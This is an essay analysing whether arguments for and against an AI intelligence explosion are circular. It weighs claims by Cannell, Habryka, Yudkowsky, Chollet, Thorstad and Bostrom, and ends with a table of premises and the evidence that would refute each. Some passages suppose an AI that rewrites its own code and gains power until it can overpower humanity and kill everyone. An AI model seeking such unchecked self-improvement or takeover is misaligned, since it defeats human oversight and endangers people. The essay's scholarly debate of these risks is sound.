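The premises of any valid argument lead to its conclusion, so that alone doesn't make them circular. A premise can be controversial without being circular, but it needs some support of its own and some observation that could show it to be false. For example, someone who says that a lottery ticket won't win because it is a losing ticket begs the question. If they say instead that it won't win because the shop sold it after the draw, the time printed on the ticket can settle the dispute, whatever anyone thinks of the ticket's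 chances.

### The sceptical argument in three steps

Reduced to its skeleton, the case against an intelligence explosion is:

1. An explosion needs large, rapid gains from better software, better hardware or more hardware.
2. A slightly superhuman AI will not quickly find large gains in any of these.
3. So there will be no explosion.

The logic is valid, and most people who expect an explosion accept step 1, so the argument's success depends on step 2. Without support, step 2 begs the question, because it denies the reason these people expect an explosion, which is that they think a slightly superhuman AI would find such gains.

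Sceptics can repair the argument by replacing step 2 with narrower claims that have their own evidence. This is easy for hardware supply, because we know that chip factories take years to build without assuming anything about intelligence explosions. It is harder for software, because nobody knows how far present algorithms are from the best possible ones.

Because nobody has found a much better design, sceptics often conclude that none exists. Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that evolution and human researchers have both explored the possible designs, so a dramatically better one is now unlikely. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* asked whether there could be a more efficient algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

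A failed search is still evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose we start with even odds that a hundredfold gain in software exists. If researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding it by now, their failure lowers the probability that it exists to about 9%. If the chance was only 20%, the probability falls to about 44%. AI has recently improved on old algorithms for multiplying matrices and for 3SUM, so decades of human searching can miss things, and the 90% estimate is probably too high.

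A proof that no better method exists is much stronger evidence than a failed search for one. OpenAI's proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4 applies to every researcher, however intelligent. No comparable proof exists for learning algorithms in general. A sceptic can fall back on the weaker claim that better designs exist but a slightly superhuman AI would need years to find them. This claim isn't circular either, because experiments can compare how quickly people and AI systems find improvements.

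One passage of Chollet's essay does assume its conclusion. Chollet wrote that future AIs would contribute to civilisation, which would in turn use them to build better AIs. In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that Chollet was assuming no AI could add more than a little to AI design, and then concluding that progress would be spread across civilisation. Chollet's arguments about bodies, culture and slow experiments don't depend on that passage.

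### Habryka's challenge to Cannell

Habryka made a similar complaint in 2023, in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. The essay attributes several assumptions to Yudkowsky, including that the brain is inefficient as both hardware and software, and says that if these are false, there is little or no room for recursive self-improvement. Habryka replied that the case for much smarter AI doesn't need these assumptions, because even if the brain were highly efficient, an AI could surpass people by using huge data centres or running much faster.

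Habryka then restated Cannell's apparent claim that a smarter-than-human intelligence "cannot make enormous hardware or software progress" in a fairly short time. Habryka said this had nothing to do with efficiency, because the real bottlenecks were algorithms and GPU production, and a lack of energy wasn't limiting either one. If that was right, Cannell's essay asserted a version of step 2 without supporting it, and much of its physics was irrelevant to that step.

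Cannell replied that this was an efficiency argument after all, because efficiency includes how much intelligence a dollar buys. An AI that improves itself has to either model the world better per operation or get more operations per dollar or joule. This reply is correct, but it defines "efficiency" so broadly that the word covers everything in dispute. Evidence that the brain uses few joules then supports only part of the claim.

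Cannell also argued that the different kinds of efficiency are linked, because the end of miniaturisation affects the cost, speed and power use of chips together. GPU power use was already roughly doubling with each generation, and energy could soon make up most of the cost of running GPUs. That is a good reason to expect slower hardware progress over several years. But as a reply in the same thread observed, an AI that rewrites its own code doesn't change the physics of the chips it runs on, so the chips' heat limits are weak evidence about software progress.

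When pressed on this, Cannell explained that the physics was mostly relevant to nanotechnology. If an AI could easily build computers a million times more efficient than the brain, Cannell would find Yudkowsky's forecast more plausible. Once both sides agreed that no such shortcut existed, the main question would be how much software could still be improved. Cannell concedes a good deal to Habryka here. The case isn't circular, because Cannell has separate arguments about software, but they are weaker than the ones about hardware.

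Another answer was that foom becomes less likely over time. As hardware improves and mostly well-behaved AI systems spread, a newly built AI would have to overtake a more capable civilisation. This is also a substantive claim, but it is about how easily an AI could take over, and AI might improve just as fast in a well-defended world.

Finally, Cannell limited the essay's target to Yudkowsky's specific forecast that an AI slightly smarter than people, running on existing hardware, would improve itself by many orders of magnitude within days or even hours. Another reader took Cannell to mean that developers could train an AI somewhat smarter than people, but that it could not suddenly get six orders of magnitude more out of the same hardware during its training. Cannell largely agreed, adding that such an AI would probably keep learning, so its training would never really end. The reader concluded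 that anyone who predicts a sudden gain of more than two orders of magnitude on the training hardware should first answer Cannell's objections.

The narrower claim is much easier to defend without circular reasoning. Its defenders can support it with measurements of how long chips take to arrive and how long training runs last. But it no longer rebuts the broader claim that Habryka described, because a "fairly short time" could mean a year or two. One commenter suggested changing the essay's title so that readers would not expect a rebuttal of Yudkowsky's more general view.

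### A power bill that assumes no explosion

One of Cannell's calculations does come close to assuming its conclusion. Cannell says that a superintelligence able to overpower humanity must, almost by definition, have more intelligence than humanity does, and that this implies a certain amount of computation and energy. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Matching one human brain takes about 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts.
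2. Overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains.
3. The AI therefore needs 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts.

That is about thirty times the total energy use of the United States, so Cannell considers it impossible in the near term. But an intelligence explosion would consist largely of reducing the 10 kilowatts, so holding that figure fixed assumes that no explosion happens. Cannell acknowledges that a millionfold gain in efficiency would bring the requirement down to 100 megawatts. The calculation therefore shows how much an explosion would have to achieve, but it doesn't show that an explosion can't happen.

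The figure of 10 billion brains is also doubtful. One reader thought it was at least five orders of magnitude too high, partly because people coordinate badly. That would make it at most 100,000 brains. At 10 kilowatts each, AI equivalent to 100,000 brains would need one gigawatt, the output of a large power plant.

### Would the same reasoning have ruled out humans?

An argument "proves too much" if its reasoning also leads to a conclusion we know is false. The obvious test is the rise of humans over other apes. Chollet, for example, argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asked why this didn't also prove that humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees.

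A reader put the same problem to Cannell as a dilemma. If ape brains were already close to the Pareto frontier, being close to it did not stop humans from far surpassing apes. If they weren't, Cannell needs to explain why human brains are close to it when ape brains are not.

An observer a few million years ago could have predicted that no ape would ever far surpass the others, because neurons were already efficient cells, evolution had been refining neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years, and brains grew only slowly. Each premise is reasonable, but the prediction would have been wrong. Cannell estimates that humans needed only about ten times as much computation for learning as other primates to reach the threshold for language. In this estimate, larger brains supplied a factor of three, a longer childhood another factor of three, and small changes in design the rest.

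Cannell replies that culture made the difference. Once language let knowledge outlive individuals, the experience available to a learner grew with the whole population over time, which no increase in the size of one brain could match. Cannell thinks this can happen only once because a computer is either universal or not, with no levels above universality.

The reply names a relevant difference between the two cases. But it also shows that the observer, who listed neurons, circuits and brain size, left out the way brains share what they learn. A sceptic about AI therefore has to show that no comparable change is available to machines.

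Cannell's readers suggested several advantages that a digital mind might have over a human one. People can pass on only part of what they know through language, so when a great scientist dies, much of their skill and intuition is lost. A developer who copied a digital scientist would keep all of it. Developers might also add capacity to a mind that had stopped improving, or repurpose part of its visual system for mathematics. Cannell accepted that much of people's intuition is lost when they die, but thought that civilisation had already recorded most of the important knowledge.

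The comparison with universal computers does little to support Cannell's claim that the transition happens only once. Universal computers can still differ in speed by many orders of magnitude, so reaching universality doesn't imply that the large gains are over. The claim needs separate evidence, such as trials in which copied minds pooled their experience and gained very little.

The test has limits, however. It counts against general arguments from efficiency or from a long search, but hardly at all against arguments about speed, because humans took many thousands of years to build their lead over other apes. Arguments about chip supply pass it easily, because the evolution of human intelligence didn't depend on manufactured hardware. And one large jump doesn't show that another will follow.

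### Do believers assume that large gains exist?

Cannell made the reverse accusation in the same discussion. A reader had tried to summarise the argument for foom, and the summary included an AI that was already superintelligent. Cannell objected that this "presumes the conclusion at the onset" and proposed starting again:

1. Someone creates an AI a bit smarter than people.
2. It rewrites its own code to create a smarter AI, which does the same.
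3. When the gains from software run out, it builds nanotechnology or finds some other way to get far better hardware.
4. It ends up with more intelligence than all of humanity and uses it to kill everyone.

Cannell and Yudkowsky agree on step 1 and disagree about the rest. The complaint is fair because, although a superintelligence might well find improvements that people can't imagine, that can't explain how an AI becomes superintelligent in the first place. Without further evidence, step 2 of this argument is just the opposite of step 2 of the sceptical argument.

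Thorstad finds the same fault in philosophers' defenses of the singularity hypothesis. Chalmers wrote that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs and to a further increase of well over 10%. Thorstad points out that this only restates the proportionality thesis, so the example of Turing is the only support left for it. Bostrom suggested that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might improve rapidly once it could apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad calls these restatements of the "core hope" behind the hypothesis, because Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

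Another of Bostrom's arguments fails because it relies on a false premise. The premise was not circular, so historical data could refute it. In Bostrom's model, an AI doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months and becomes infinitely intelligent after 18 months, which requires AI to become easier to improve as it gets smarter. Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that computers had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort. But the study by Bloom and his co-authors found that the effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold.

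The choice of equation in a mathematical model can also hide an assumption. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. The standard equation leaves out this kind of growth, so a modeller who gets an infinite curve from that equation has partly assumed the result by choosing it.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader complaint about people who predict that AI will destroy the world, which is that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. A commenter replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. Both have a point, but the complaint is weaker for self-improvement than for doom in general, because economists now estimate the returns to research and METR has measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. If AI took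 over all the research and progress then slowed down, believers in an explosion would have been wrong.

Secrecy makes these premises harder to test. Cannell admits to holding back some evidence against foom, because collecting it is much the same as searching for the design of a powerful AI. People who expect foom can give the same reason for withholding evidence, since a convincing plan for a self-improving AI could help someone build one. One commenter claimed that Cannell knew of a possible source of a sudden jump and had left it out to protect intellectual property. Readers can't check such claims, so private evidence on either side deserves little weight.

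### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is on those who believe in a singularity, because sustained acceleration across several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary. He thinks it should have a low probability until strong evidence supports it, and that showing it is physically possible isn't enough. In a post for Princeton CITP, Felten agrees and adds that believers must explain why a singularity hasn't happened already.

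That last demand is easy to meet, because until recently no machine could do AI research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites sixty years without any system that could keep improving itself on its own, and a smooth fall in the loss of AI models, with no sign of acceleration. The sixty years are weak evidence, again because machines could not do AI research until recently. The argument from loss was better because new data could contradict it, and within months the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast. AI may not have caused that change, but sceptics can no longer cite a smooth fall in loss as evidence.

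Williams also thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but warns that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. General caution about dramatic forecasts has recently misled people about AI. Williams gives the example of a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This suggests that a low starting probability should change quickly as evidence arrives, though one failure doesn't discredit caution, and an intelligence explosion is a far larger claim than a medal.

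The burden of proof also depends on how strong each side's claim is. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, so Felten needs to raise only a reasonable doubt to defeat that claim. Someone who says an explosion is impossible takes on an equally heavy burden. Thorstad avoids it by arguing only that the hypothesis is improbable.

Deciding what to do is a separate question. Cannell recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had shown that it would, but the possible harm was so great that they did the calculations before going ahead. A reader argued similarly that even if each of Cannell's objections was probably right, the remaining danger from AI would justify much the same precautions. Cannell was fairly sympathetic. Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe above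 50% and Cannell put it at perhaps 5–10%, but Cannell saw no obvious major difference in the policies that followed.

### What would test the premises?

Fast progress alone would not settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. It compares how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity with how much harder it makes the next gain. If one more point of capability made research 8% more productive but the next point 10% harder to reach, the loop could not sustain itself, though extra money and chips might keep progress fast for years. If the same point made research 12% more productive and the next point still 10% harder to reach, the loop would sustain itself, even if it started slowly.

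A few generations of improving AI would not settle the question either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues that researchers need to follow several generations and measure whether each one makes the next easier to produce, how long each takes, what resources it uses and whether its gains carry over to other fields. Relatively little research addresses such questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found only 60 papers on the conditions, limits and safety of self-improvement, the smallest group in its survey.

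The table lists the main arguments and the premise each depends on. The last row does the same for the case for an intelligence explosion.

| Argument | Key premise | Independent support | What would refute the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical limits | Limits on closed or perfectly reliable systems also stop ordinary AI research | Valid proofs, but about closed or perfectly reliable systems | AI that improves its successors through experiments and imperfect tests |
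| Physical limits | Practical computers can't be much more efficient than the brain | Slowing miniaturisation and the energy cost of moving data | A practical computer far more efficient than the brain |
| Chip supply | New hardware arrives too slowly for foom | Construction and delivery times | A many-fold rise in the world's computing power within weeks |
| No better algorithms | A long search has already found most of the large gains | Evolution and engineers both arrived at neural networks | A general AI that needs a thousandth of the usual training compute |
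| Bodies and culture | AI can't speed up the experience that intelligence needs | Children who grow up in isolation; slow experiments in biology | AI that masters unfamiliar real-world work after brief experience |
| Harder ideas | Difficulty rises faster than AI's research effort | Falling research productivity in many fields | Progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware after full automation |
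| Slow experiments | Better thinking can't make up for scarce computation | Estimates from other industries; long training runs | Automated researchers that greatly speed up frontier progress without more chips |
| Extraordinary claims | Sustained acceleration is very unlikely in advance | Most rapid growth eventually levels off | Strong evidence could outweigh it, such as several generations that each bring larger gains sooner |
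| The case for an explosion | Each gain leads to another at least as large, over many rounds | Some estimates of the returns to research above 1; recent acceleration at AI companies | Full automation of AI research, followed by a lasting slowdown after only modest gains |
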